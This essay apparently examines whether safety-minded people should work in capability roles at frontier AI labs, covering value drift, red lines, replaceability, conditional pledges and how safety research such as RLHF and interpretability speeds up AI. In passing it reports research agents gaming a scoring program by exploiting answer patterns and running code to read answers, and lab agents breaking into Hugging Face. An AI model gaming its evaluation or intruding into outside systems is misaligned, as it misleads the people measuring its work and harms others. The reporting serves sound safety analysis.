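- **Limiting the damage in a corrupt institution.** A person might rise through the ranks and resign dramatically when something especially bad happens. Pace pointed to Kokotajlo but thought most well-meaning people too weak to resist the pressures inside. Chan said successes were so rare that "there's a reason we keep talking about Daniel Kokotajlo".
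- **Telling the public the truth from a senior post.** Pace imagined a lab leader who regularly went on major platforms to say that the technology would kill everyone and that governments must shut it all down. Chan knew of no such person and thought nobody could build a company worth billions while talking like that. Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown in 2026 came closer, but Amodei was not asking anyone to shut Anthropic down.
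- **Staying in power without a plan.** Someone who sees no way to do good and cannot speak openly might still stay, so that at least one opponent of the project has power. Pace was reluctant to endorse this and doubted that it applied when extinction was at stake. He would limit it to a handful of very influential people, because a project could otherwise end up depending on staff who oppose it. Chan answered that most people who think they are in this position are wrong.

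Chan accepted that the exceptions could exist in principle, but guessed that fewer than ten of the thousands of people who had joined a lab citing safety had met any of them. The guess was not based on a count, and he was arguing a side he had been assigned. Still, Pace agreed that such people were rare and that fewer people should work at the labs. An ordinary pretraining engineer would not meet any of the four conditions just by being more worried than their colleagues.

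Pace and Chan disagreed more about what these people should do instead. Pace guessed that the labs employed about 100 safety researchers and 100 policy researchers, and doubted that independent organisations had room for them all. He thought most would have to "go home", meaning take a job at another technology or trading company for 50% to 100% of their former pay, and he found that acceptable. Chan saw better openings, and blamed safety nonprofits' trouble hiring on money and a lack of social support. On either view, the lack of a good safety job elsewhere does not justify taking a capability job.

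### Value drift and pay

Chan's doubts come largely from value drift after people join, meaning a gradual change in their views caused by surroundings and incentives rather than argument. An expert in the survey described how someone might go to OpenAI or DeepMind to learn about machine learning, make friends there, come to admire the systems, and end up believing that AI risk is overblown, without hearing any argument for this that would have convinced them at the start. Another expert had noticed that people at capability labs tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected wishful thinking and conformity. Chan added that labs select for agreeable people and that people underestimate peer pressure.

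80,000 Hours thinks a complete change of mind is unlikely, because the leading companies are somewhat worried about the risks themselves. Samuel Marks said that more senior employees are more concerned (Fortune, 2026), which also counts against the simplest version of value drift. But people may keep their estimate of the danger and change their minds about what it requires of them. The blogger lovkush describes meeting an Anthropic capability researcher at a party in 2026. The researcher first defended the job by saying that customers find Anthropic's products valuable. When asked whether AI could cause human extinction within the next few decades, the researcher immediately replied, "Yes, of course." This is only one researcher, and lovkush admits to remembering the conversation poorly.

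Drift in someone's views is hard to prove, because colleagues at a lab may have good arguments, and a person persuaded by those arguments looks much like one who has conformed. People who spend all their time with pessimists about AI face similar pressure in the other direction, although they have less money at stake.

Pay adds to the pressure because much of it comes as company shares, so an employee who concludes that the lab should stop would lose money if it did. 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay longer than they think they should for this reason. It also says that governments and independent testing groups may hesitate to hire someone who still has a financial stake in a lab.

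Carlsmith recognised the conflict and decided to accept Anthropic equity for now. His reasons included donations as well as personal ones such as security and family, and he plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. Another Anthropic employee, discussing his decision, said that friends, a stable high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know put far more pressure on their own judgement than equity did, but did not claim that this was true of everyone. For someone like that, refusing shares would remove only a small part of the pressure. The expert who described value drift would support taking a capability job to learn skills only if the person kept friends who worry about AI risk and kept reading research about it.

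### Red lines and outside panels

Pace suggested stronger precautions. Before they start, new employees could publish their red lines, the events that would make them leave. They could also appoint a panel of three outsiders, such as Pace, Chan and Kokotajlo, meet with it every quarter, and quit if two of the three "fired" them. This would give the decision to people with no shares in the company and no friends on the team. Chan doubted that anyone would agree to this, or that a lab would hire them if they did, though he and Pace both wanted to see someone try.

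lovkush put a milder version to the Anthropic researcher at the party, who thought that published red lines would become a "checkbox exercise" of copied statements with no consequences. lovkush then suggested that staff post a statement every six months that they had weighed the risks and benefits and decided to stay or leave. By the end the proposal had shrunk to a private conversation every six months. The researcher could find no good reason to refuse it, but the two parted without exchanging contact details.

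At least one Anthropic employee has written down personal commitments, some of them before joining, and has published a sample. The employee would leave if they concluded that Anthropic was bad for the world overall, if they lost confidence in the integrity of its leaders, or if the company abolished the trust that appoints a majority of its board and did not replace it with a good alternative. They would also consider it a reason to leave if the company severely or wilfully violated its responsible scaling policy or misled the public about it. They promised not to count pay or planned donations as a reason to stay.

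After version 3.0 of the policy, a critic asked the employee what could still count as a violation, given that the company could rewrite the policy whenever it became too burdensome. A red line based on a company's own rules changes whenever the company changes them. It would be firmer if it were tied to an event that outsiders could check, such as training a model above a stated level of ability without a safeguard the employee had specified in advance.

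A public pledge doesn't guarantee that its signers will keep it. In 2018 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, a senior Google scientist, pledged not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner, who quit, points out that both stayed when Google signed its deal with the Pentagon. He writes that "Pledges of conscience often vaporize on contact with power" and thinks the honest choices for people in that position are to explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit.

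Nobody is publicly known to have joined a lab under an outside panel like Pace's. Trying to do so would be informative even if it failed. Pace thought that nobody could ethically work at a company unwilling to hire someone on those terms.

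## Does one person's refusal slow anything down?

People who take capability jobs despite their worries often say that turning one down would achieve nothing, because the lab would hire somebody else. 80,000 Hours thinks this argument "isn't that strong". Hiring is imperfect, but the person who gets the offer will probably do the work better than the runner-up. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent, in which case a new recruit adds to the total work done instead of just displacing another candidate.

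Both points show that replacement is incomplete, but they don't show how much work goes undone. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. A rough calculation is still useful because it shows which facts matter most.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a lab has 1,000 equally productive researchers and one of them leaves. A replacement does 70% of the work that person would have done, so the lab loses 0.3 of a researcher, or 0.03% of its research labour. Suppose also that 1% more research labour speeds up progress by 0.4%. The effect is less than one for one because research also needs computing power. The departure then slows the lab by 0.012%, which adds about two hours to work that would have taken two years.

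Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Delay to the lab over two years |
|---|---|
| None | about 2 hours |
| The lab has 200 researchers | about 10 hours |
| Nobody replaces the researcher | about 7 hours |
| The replacement does 95% of the work | about 20 minutes |
| 1% more labour speeds progress by 1% | about 5 hours |
| 1% more labour speeds progress by 0.1% | about half an hour |
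| The researcher is worth twenty ordinary ones | under 2 days |
| 100 ordinary researchers leave | about 9 days |

The last two figures are probably too low. A lab that loses someone who does the work of twenty ordinary researchers will struggle to find a replacement who can do 70% of it. If an ordinary researcher takes over, the delay is about five and a half days. A lab that loses 100 people at once will also struggle to replace them, and if the replacements do only 30% of the work, the delay is about 20 days.

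For an ordinary researcher, though, the delay is small even when every assumption favours refusal. If a lab of 200 finds no replacement and makes 1% more progress with 1% more labour, one departure delays its work by less than four days.

These delays also affect only one lab, while the others continue. If that lab was not in the lead, slowing it down may not change when the first dangerous system arrives. If it hires a replacement from a rival, part of the delay moves to the rival. 80,000 Hours points out that speeding up one company can speed up others, through leaks or by provoking them to race, but that companies also compete for the same chips, staff and investment. Slowing one lab might therefore reduce the pressure on its rivals to race, or leave more resources for them.

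### Researchers and computing power

The least certain input is the 0.4, which represents how much progress depends on researchers rather than computing power. In a simple economic model, a lab that divides its research budget efficiently gains as much from the last dollar spent on staff as from the last dollar spent on computing. For a small change in staff, the figure is then roughly the share of the budget that goes to people, or less if researchers duplicate one another's work. A figure of 0.4 would fit a lab that spends 40% of its research budget on people, but it would be closer to 0.1 at a lab that spends 90% on computing.

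How much large departures would slow a lab depends on how easily computing power can replace people. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each lab's ratio of computing power to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing, and used this to estimate the elasticity of substitution. If that number is above 1, computing power and people can largely replace each other, while if it is near 0, a lab needs them in fixed proportions, and more of one is useless without more of the other.

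The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between staff and computing power was 2.58, which means that a lab could make up for lost staff by buying more computing power. A second estimate, which accounted for the greater computing power needed for experiments on larger models, was about zero, which means that it could not. Both estimates used the same 27 observations.

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are weak. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if it did.

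If the second estimate is right, a lab with just enough people for its computers would lose about 22 days if 100 people left, rather than the nine in the worked example. But a lab that already had more ideas than it could test would lose almost no time, because its computers would still limit its progress.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports some evidence that research labour matters a great deal. In three subfields of AI, historical data suggest that growth in research labour more than offsets the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, but the paper describes the evidence on whether computing power is a bottleneck as mixed. Pachocki, who has seen this research from the inside, writes that meaningful algorithmic progress "tends to correlate with access to compute". That might mean that computing power produces the ideas, or that the labs with the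 most of it also attract the best people.

### When AI does the research

Labs are handing more of their research to AI, which could reduce the leverage of anyone who leaves. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours also needed at least one human intervention, according to September figures reported by Fortune (2026).

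Partial automation can make the remaining people more important. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour among the possible bottlenecks, because AI agents may help with only some parts of the research process. If agents finish their part quickly but a person must still judge the results, progress depends more on how many such people the lab has. In the worked example, the 0.4 would rise towards 1. Once AI could do every step, the figure would fall to zero, and a resignation would no longer slow the lab.

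The 88% figure counts how often a human took part, not how much work the human did, so it doesn't show how close that point is. One engineer might steer dozens of changes a day with a few words for each. If so, Google would still need people but perhaps far fewer of them, and those who stayed could easily take over a departing colleague's agents.

More recent statements suggest the labs are moving towards needing fewer people. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) covers a November interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He was using the term loosely, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so this doesn't flatly contradict the October report. By the time Anthropic filed for its stock market listing, Claude was writing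 over 90% of the company's code, up from more than 80% in May. A researcher who hopes to slow a lab by withholding labour probably has more power to do so now than in a few years.

### What followed Coxon's post

In the worked example, an ordinary pretraining researcher who leaves delays the lab by a couple of hours. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic also drew attention, and Fortune reported that his post had passed 150 million views by September 10.

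Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", while Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on legislation to pause AI development. In the UK, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that by September 12, three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate were backing the same bill.

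That weekend Dario Amodei published his call to slow capability gains. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours, as Martin recounts, and AI stocks fell in the days that followed.

Much of this was under way before Coxon posted. Pachocki's essay expressing hope for voluntary slowdowns appeared on September 6, two days before the resignation. Sam Altman had spoken in July of a "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had also paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

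Amodei says the acceleration of AI progress since the summer and the Hugging Face attack changed his mind. He doesn't name Coxon's resignation as a reason. His essay also commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, which a company is unlikely to have settled in the about four days after Coxon's post. The bipartisan push behind the bill also began before the resignation, which the article about the three senators describes as having "reignited" it.

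Coxon's clearest effect was on what other people said in public. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, gave his estimate of the risk in a reply to Coxon, and he probably wouldn't have posted it that week otherwise. Coxon's post also gave politicians an occasion to take a position. Martin names the Amodei essay as the most immediate cause of the change in mood, with the Hugging Face attack, evidence that people were trying to misuse AI for bioweapons research, and the cumulative effect of many warnings as underlying causes. On that account, Coxon's warning was one of many, though unusually prominent.

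The replaceability argument applies to public attention too. Lichtenberg describes research on information cascades, in which people adopt a belief because they see many others holding it. Small accidents, such as which accounts share a post first, can start a cascade. If the public was ready for a warning like Coxon's by September, another researcher's post might have set off the same reaction a few weeks later. Coxon would then have made the reaction happen sooner, which still has some value when AI is advancing quickly.

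Attention can also encourage racing. On the day Coxon posted, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead on AI, Axios reported. *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) reports that President Trump at first largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering.

Training continued. Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and Google released four Gemini 4 models that autumn. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic of being "pedal-to-the-metal" on self-improving AI while warning the public about it, in the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The institute campaigns against that kind of AI, but its evidence includes Anthropic's own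 listing documents, where the company said it might "imminently" reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI.

Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, or about 1,000 hours, which is roughly 500 times the two hours in the worked example. If Coxon's post caused one five-hundredth of that delay, it slowed Anthropic as much as the loss of his labour did. This comparison overstates the post's effect, because a lab can keep improving its models in other ways while it waits to pretrain. But he had little labour to withdraw after four months at the company, so his influence on others probably mattered more.

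Few people who resign can expect the audience Coxon had, so resigning mainly to warn the public offers a small chance of a large effect.

### Conditional pledges

A researcher who quits alone makes the whole sacrifice and can expect only a tiny effect. As a comment under *What if AI safety employees unionised* points out, they also give up their bargaining power, because a company has little reason to negotiate with someone who has gone. A conditional pledge is meant to solve both problems. Each person promises to stop once a set number of others have promised the same, and nobody has to act before then.

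*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on LessWrong in May 2026, describes a pledge by lab staff to stop advancing AI models for a set number of months once a set number of employees at every frontier lab have signed. Signatories could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and refuse everything except safety projects. An initial survey would find out what terms people might accept, and a website would then publish a running count for each lab without naming the labs. The labs would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, and two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

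The pledge's main advantage is that researchers give up little by signing unless it takes effect, and by then each of them is acting with many others. Suppose half the researchers in the worked example stopped for six months and nobody replaced them. The lab would fall about six weeks behind, similar to the delay Anthropic chose. If the second of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is right, the delay could be nearer three months. Since the same would happen at every lab, the objection that others would carry on is much weaker. A long list of signatures is also expected to move governments before anyone stops work, because the signatories would have promised to make a serious sacrifice.

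The pledge's threshold is hard to set. If it is 50 people per lab and only those 50 stop, a lab of 1,000 loses less than four days in six months. A higher threshold would slow labs more, but the lab with the fewest worried staff could then keep the pledge from ever taking effect. Leaving that lab out wouldn't work for long. One commenter estimated in May, from a general index of model capabilities, that the labs they trusted least were two to five months behind the leader. A year-long halt would therefore need xAI's researchers too.

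Signatories might also break their promise, since each would personally be better off staying at work while the others stopped. They could lose their jobs, and someone on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled workers, would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face consequences beyond losing a job. The person who proposed the pledge could not organise it and saw no risk-free way to check that signatories worked at a lab.

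*What if AI safety employees unionised* suggests a contract in which staff of one company agree to resign together if it crosses specified red lines. A third party would keep the names secret, tell the employer how many had signed, and perhaps decide whether a line had been crossed. The employer's best response would be to look for ways to continue without technically crossing a line. The post considers this contract more realistic than a union, because US law doesn't oblige companies to bargain over business strategy, excludes supervisors from unions, and lets employers permanently replace workers who strike for economic reasons. Labour lawyer Matt Bruenig thought the post too pessimistic about unions and partly persuaded its writer.

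No group of frontier lab staff is publicly known to have signed a conditional pledge to stop capability work. The more than 1,000 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the government for help but made no commitments about their own work. Some Google DeepMind staff in London have discussed "research strikes", but over military contracts. Physicists collectively boycotted Star Wars funding in the 1980s, but their pledge was unconditional and most could keep their university posts.

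Lab staff have, however, made a joint threat that worked. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, employees threatened to leave, and he returned and replaced the board. Altman appeared ready to take them to Microsoft, so they might not have been left unemployed. Staff who wanted to stop capability work would have less leverage, because stopping it could reduce the value of their own shares and no rival lab would have a reason to hire them for refusing. But the episode shows that a frontier lab can give way within days when enough of its staff are prepared to leave.

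## Can safety work be separated from capability work?

Conditional pledges and safety-only roles depend on people being able to tell safety work from capability work. But some of the most influential safety research of the past decade has also made AI more powerful or easier to sell.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call it a capability externality when a change meant to improve some measure of a model's safety also makes the model better at ordinary tasks. They don't consider the extra ability bad in itself, since a more intelligent model may avoid accidents that a weaker one would cause. But it could also do more damage if it went wrong or someone misused it, so a project that raises both safety and ability may or may not reduce the total risk.

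### How human feedback made chatbots useful

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, so it may answer a question with more questions. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful and honest answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better. RLHF turns those comparisons into training:

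1. **People compare outputs.** Developers give the model a prompt and collect two or more answers. A person marks the one they prefer, and raters repeat this for thousands of prompts.
2. **A reward model learns their preferences.** This is a second neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. Developers train it until the gap between two scores predicts which answer people choose. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for A means 73%.
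3. **The original model trains against the reward model.** It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually stops the model from moving too far from its starting point, because it might otherwise find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

Developers can then collect comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the process. They often begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers that people have written.

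Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 for safety reasons. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions and train it to take the highly rated ones. He expected this to run into trouble with very capable systems, which might mislead the people rating them. He was more interested in methods that could handle that problem, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human. But most machine learning researchers he talked to considered even the basic version impractical because human judgments are expensive. He wanted to show that the basic version worked so that people could start on the harder ones.

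Paul Christiano's manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use feedback from real people instead of simulating it. The team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and Jan Leike took over when Christiano left at the start of 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with RLHF, in November 2022, and UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Customers also want a model that does what people ask, so RLHF was useful for making a product as well as for aligning models.

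### How much RLHF sped up AI

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended RLHF research against people in the safety community who thought it had done net harm. He made what he called a wild guess about his own effect. His work on RLHF and early language models had probably put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over three and a half years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of that period is about four days.

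Christiano's figure of four days is far longer than the two hours by which one departure delayed a lab in the earlier worked example. The comparison is loose because his figure covers the whole field and a longer period, but it suggests that a talented safety researcher can speed up AI more than most people in capability jobs do.

Christiano gave several reasons for thinking the benefits were larger. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contributions should be small. Other methods, such as imitating good answers, worked nearly as well as RLHF at the time, and companies would have adopted RLHF sooner or later. RLHF made models more useful without adding much to the abilities he thought directly relevant to catastrophe. And if nobody had used it, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more sudden shock.

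One critic in the comments estimated that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI capabilities, and credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. After some discussion, Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion figure if total AI investment was $200 billion to $500 billion, an increase of 2% to 5%. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought each of those extra dollars would speed up AI three to five times as much as a dollar of ordinary AI investment, because more of the money would go directly towards AGI.

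They still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Christiano credited the conversational format, the easy access and the public's ignorance of how good models had already become. He had seen comparisons between two OpenAI models, one trained only with supervised methods and the other with RLHF, and thought the improvement was real but modest. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which was aggressive towards users in early 2023. An outside commentator had guessed that Microsoft trained it with the next best method after RLHF. If so, that method had produced a chatbot that the critic called "economically unviable". This would be good evidence if the guess were right, but neither Christiano nor the critic knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

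Another commenter objected that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have arrived anyway too, so the work was neutral at best. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters." The same is true of the harm, so his case depends on whether having RLHF a year or two early taught safety researchers enough to be worth a few days or weeks of their time. I think that is plausible for the early work on small models, when few people were trying the method and the results were far from any product. It is less plausible for someone improving RLHF for a commercial chatbot now.

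Christiano's estimate also stops at 2020, before reinforcement learning in post-training became a major source of capability gains. Labs could reuse much of their RLHF infrastructure for this later training, though RLHF did not cause all of the gains.

### How interpretability helped design new architectures

Interpretability research can also help engineers, because understanding how a model works may show them what to build. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", small parts of a model that copy patterns from earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once and the model then reads "Harry" again, an induction head finds what followed "Harry" the first time and raises the probability of "Potter". The researchers argued that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to pick up new patterns from its prompt without further training.

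Induction heads occur in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare each piece of text, or token, with all the earlier ones. Attention is powerful but takes a lot of computation, because doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models need less computation because they keep a running summary of the text instead, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at language.

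In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used the interpretability work to find out why. They tested small models on two artificial tasks drawn from research on induction heads. In one, the model had to recall the token that had followed a special mark earlier in the sequence. In the other, it read a list of pairs, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", and had to give the number paired with one of the letters. A transformer-style model with attention scored 100% on both tasks. The two existing state space models scored 36% and 7% on the first task, and 86% and 78% on the second.

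The failures suggested that the models lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular event and comparing tokens across the text. Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, to add them. One part of the layer detects the event, another stores the token that came next, and multiplication steps between the parts compare tokens. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the artificial tasks. On ordinary web text, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was within 0.4 points of a transformer's, while earlier state space models had been at least 3.4 points behind. A hybrid with two attention layers beat the transformer by a point.

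This is a clear capability externality, because interpretability research supplied the diagnosis that shaped the design. It is less clear how much the externality mattered. Both state space models and the idea of testing models on artificial recall tasks already existed. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 forum post that drew attention to the paper, forecast that H3 and a successor called Hyena would probably not shorten timelines much and that such architectures were unlikely to become the state of the art. One commenter added that engineers had credited interpretability for earlier advances, but that none of them had lasted in the strongest models.

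That forecast now looks too confident. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced another design in the same family, again used the induction-head task as a test. A model trained on sequences of 256 tokens still solved the task on sequences of about a million. According to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, the first models of this kind fizzled out, partly because they did worse when developers made them larger. But hybrids that mix attention with layers that keep a running summary spread quickly among open models, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and IBM's Granite 4. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that combines Mamba and attention layers.

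This doesn't show that interpretability caused the whole trend. The team behind Olmo, a fully open model, found that its hybrid was about twice as efficient to train as its previous transformer, but that hybrid used a different kind of summary layer. In the team's experiments, hybrids with a version of Mamba did worse than an ordinary transformer. Interconnects estimated a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the three leading closed models uses such layers, but called this a total guess. The work on induction heads probably helped develop a useful family of designs, but nobody has shown that it measurably advanced any frontier model.

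A commenter on the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* gave a more general reason to worry about interpretability. They reasoned that any insight into how models work can serve either capabilities or alignment, and that most of the benefit would go to capabilities because far more people are looking for uses there and improvements are easier to find. Another commenter replied that the opposite might be true, because one more way to improve capabilities adds little if there are already many, while a single workable approach to alignment could be very valuable if such approaches are rare. I find the logic of this reply convincing, but it supports interpretability work only if that work does produce such an approach.

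### Which safety scores rise with general ability

RLHF and induction heads are single cases that people picked because something surprising happened. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for the overlap more systematically in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting ordinary improvements in ability as progress on safety. They asked whether models score better on safety benchmarks, the standard tests of safe behaviour, simply because they are more capable.

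Ren and colleagues began with the scores of 27 base models and 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and medical knowledge. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores that best separated the models. This gave each model one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. They then ranked the models on about two dozen measures of safety and compared each ranking with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to be less safe.

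The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, which shows what to expect from two tests of roughly the same thing. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. The main results for chat models were:

| What the safety measure tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Long-text comprehension, used in research on supervising stronger AI (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
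| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Answers that human-style judges prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Hard science questions, also used in research on supervision (GPQA) | 77.7% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy (RMS calibration error) | 20.1% |
| Social bias (three tests) | −37.3% to 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards (three tests) | −42.8% to −28.4% |
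| Behaving ethically in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP, three fields) | −87.5% to −81.1% |

About half of the benchmarks turned out to track general ability closely. Tests of what a model knows about ethics rose with capability, while tests of how it tends to behave did not. MT-Bench measures roughly what RLHF trains for, so its high correlation supports a complaint that Hendrycks and Mazeika had already made in 2022, that training on users' preferences makes models more generally capable because users prefer smarter models. (Hendrycks worked on both papers.)

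Even within one topic, the choice of measure can determine how closely safety results track capability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A direct measure of the error in a model's confidence had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy. The Brier score, another common measure, had a correlation of 95.5% because it also rewards correct answers. A researcher who used the Brier score to compare models could report better calibration when the newer model was only more accurate.

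For someone deciding what work to refuse, the study is most useful as a guide to which safety problems will shrink as models grow. If a score rises with scale anyway, a safety researcher who improves it may be adding little. That doesn't prove the researcher is speeding up AI, because Ren and colleagues compared different models and did not test how applying a safety technique changes a particular model's abilities. It would also be a mistake to assume that safety work can't speed up AI if it leaves a model's abilities alone, since making a model resist jailbreaks may let the company sell it to more customers. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and the study left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks.

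### AI systems that do alignment research

The newest case is harder than the others because the safety work consists of building a research tool. For example, in an Anthropic experiment, AI agents did better than two human researchers at getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one.

In the experiment Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a small "teacher" model labelled examples, making many mistakes, and a "student" model eight times its size learned from those labels. The teacher represented humans, and the student represented AI systems smarter than humans. The method scored 0 if the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have with perfect labels. For example, if the teacher got 60% of questions right and a student with perfect labels would get 80%, a student that got 75% would score 0.75.

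Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked in parallel for five days. Each proposed ideas, ran experiments, sent its predictions to a scoring program and shared its findings on a forum. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The best method, which the agents had developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The researchers then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production systems, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

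The agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On the coding task, another realised it could run the code and read off the right answer. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but they had chosen a problem with an unusually clear score and had worked hard to prevent such tricks.

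By August, agents were doing well on problems closer to real models' failures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 found post-training methods that reduce known problems such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, one problem at a time. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each human had up to eight hours to develop an idea but, unlike the agents, could not keep testing and revising it. Giving the agents the humans' ideas to start from did not improve the agents' results.

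Very little in these systems is specific to safety. The agents propose a change to training, run it, read a score and try again. If someone replaced the score with a test of programming ability, the same agents would be doing capability research. They may be better suited to it, because capability research more often has a clear score to aim at. Anthropic says that alignment research, "unlike capabilities research", often involves "fuzzier" problems that are much harder to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes early stages of automation in which humans still have to judge whether a result will hold outside the experiment, whether a model has merely learned to satisfy the measure, and whether all the evidence together is enough. If agents speed up the measurable parts of research and people still do the rest, capability research is likely to gain more.

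There is some evidence against this. Owen and Bye's agents fell far short of a recent human training method, so capability research isn't easy to automate either. But the two results are hard to compare because the alignment agents only had to beat two people who had spent a week on the problem.

The choice of problem doesn't remove the overlap either. Any developer who lacks good labels would benefit from a way to get a strong model to learn well from poor ones. Anthropic pursues the problem anyway because a method that worked in general could also train agents to judge fuzzier alignment problems. That would be a real benefit, but capability researchers at the same lab would get the method at the same time.

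### Four ways to draw the line

The simplest test is the main effect of the work. People usually define capability work this way, but they usually define safety work by its aim, so a project can be both. RLHF arguably was, since Christiano meant it to help align AI and it also greatly improved chatbots. Someone who refuses capability work because of its effect on the world should judge their own projects by effect too, which is difficult because the effect may take years to appear.

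Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a more measurable standard. Researchers should report how a technique affects both general ability and safety, and show that it improves safety more than ordinary progress would. Suppose that among existing models each extra point of accuracy comes with half a point on some safety measure. A technique that adds ten points of accuracy and five of safety has improved safety only as much as a bigger model would. One that adds two points of accuracy and eight of safety has gained seven points of safety beyond the trend. More cautious researchers can aim for techniques that leave general ability unchanged.

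This is probably the best test for a technique that already exists. It is hard to apply to a discovery such as induction heads, which changes no model until someone uses it. It also leaves out commercial effects. RLHF might have passed on some benchmarks, but it would still have helped start a race between companies.

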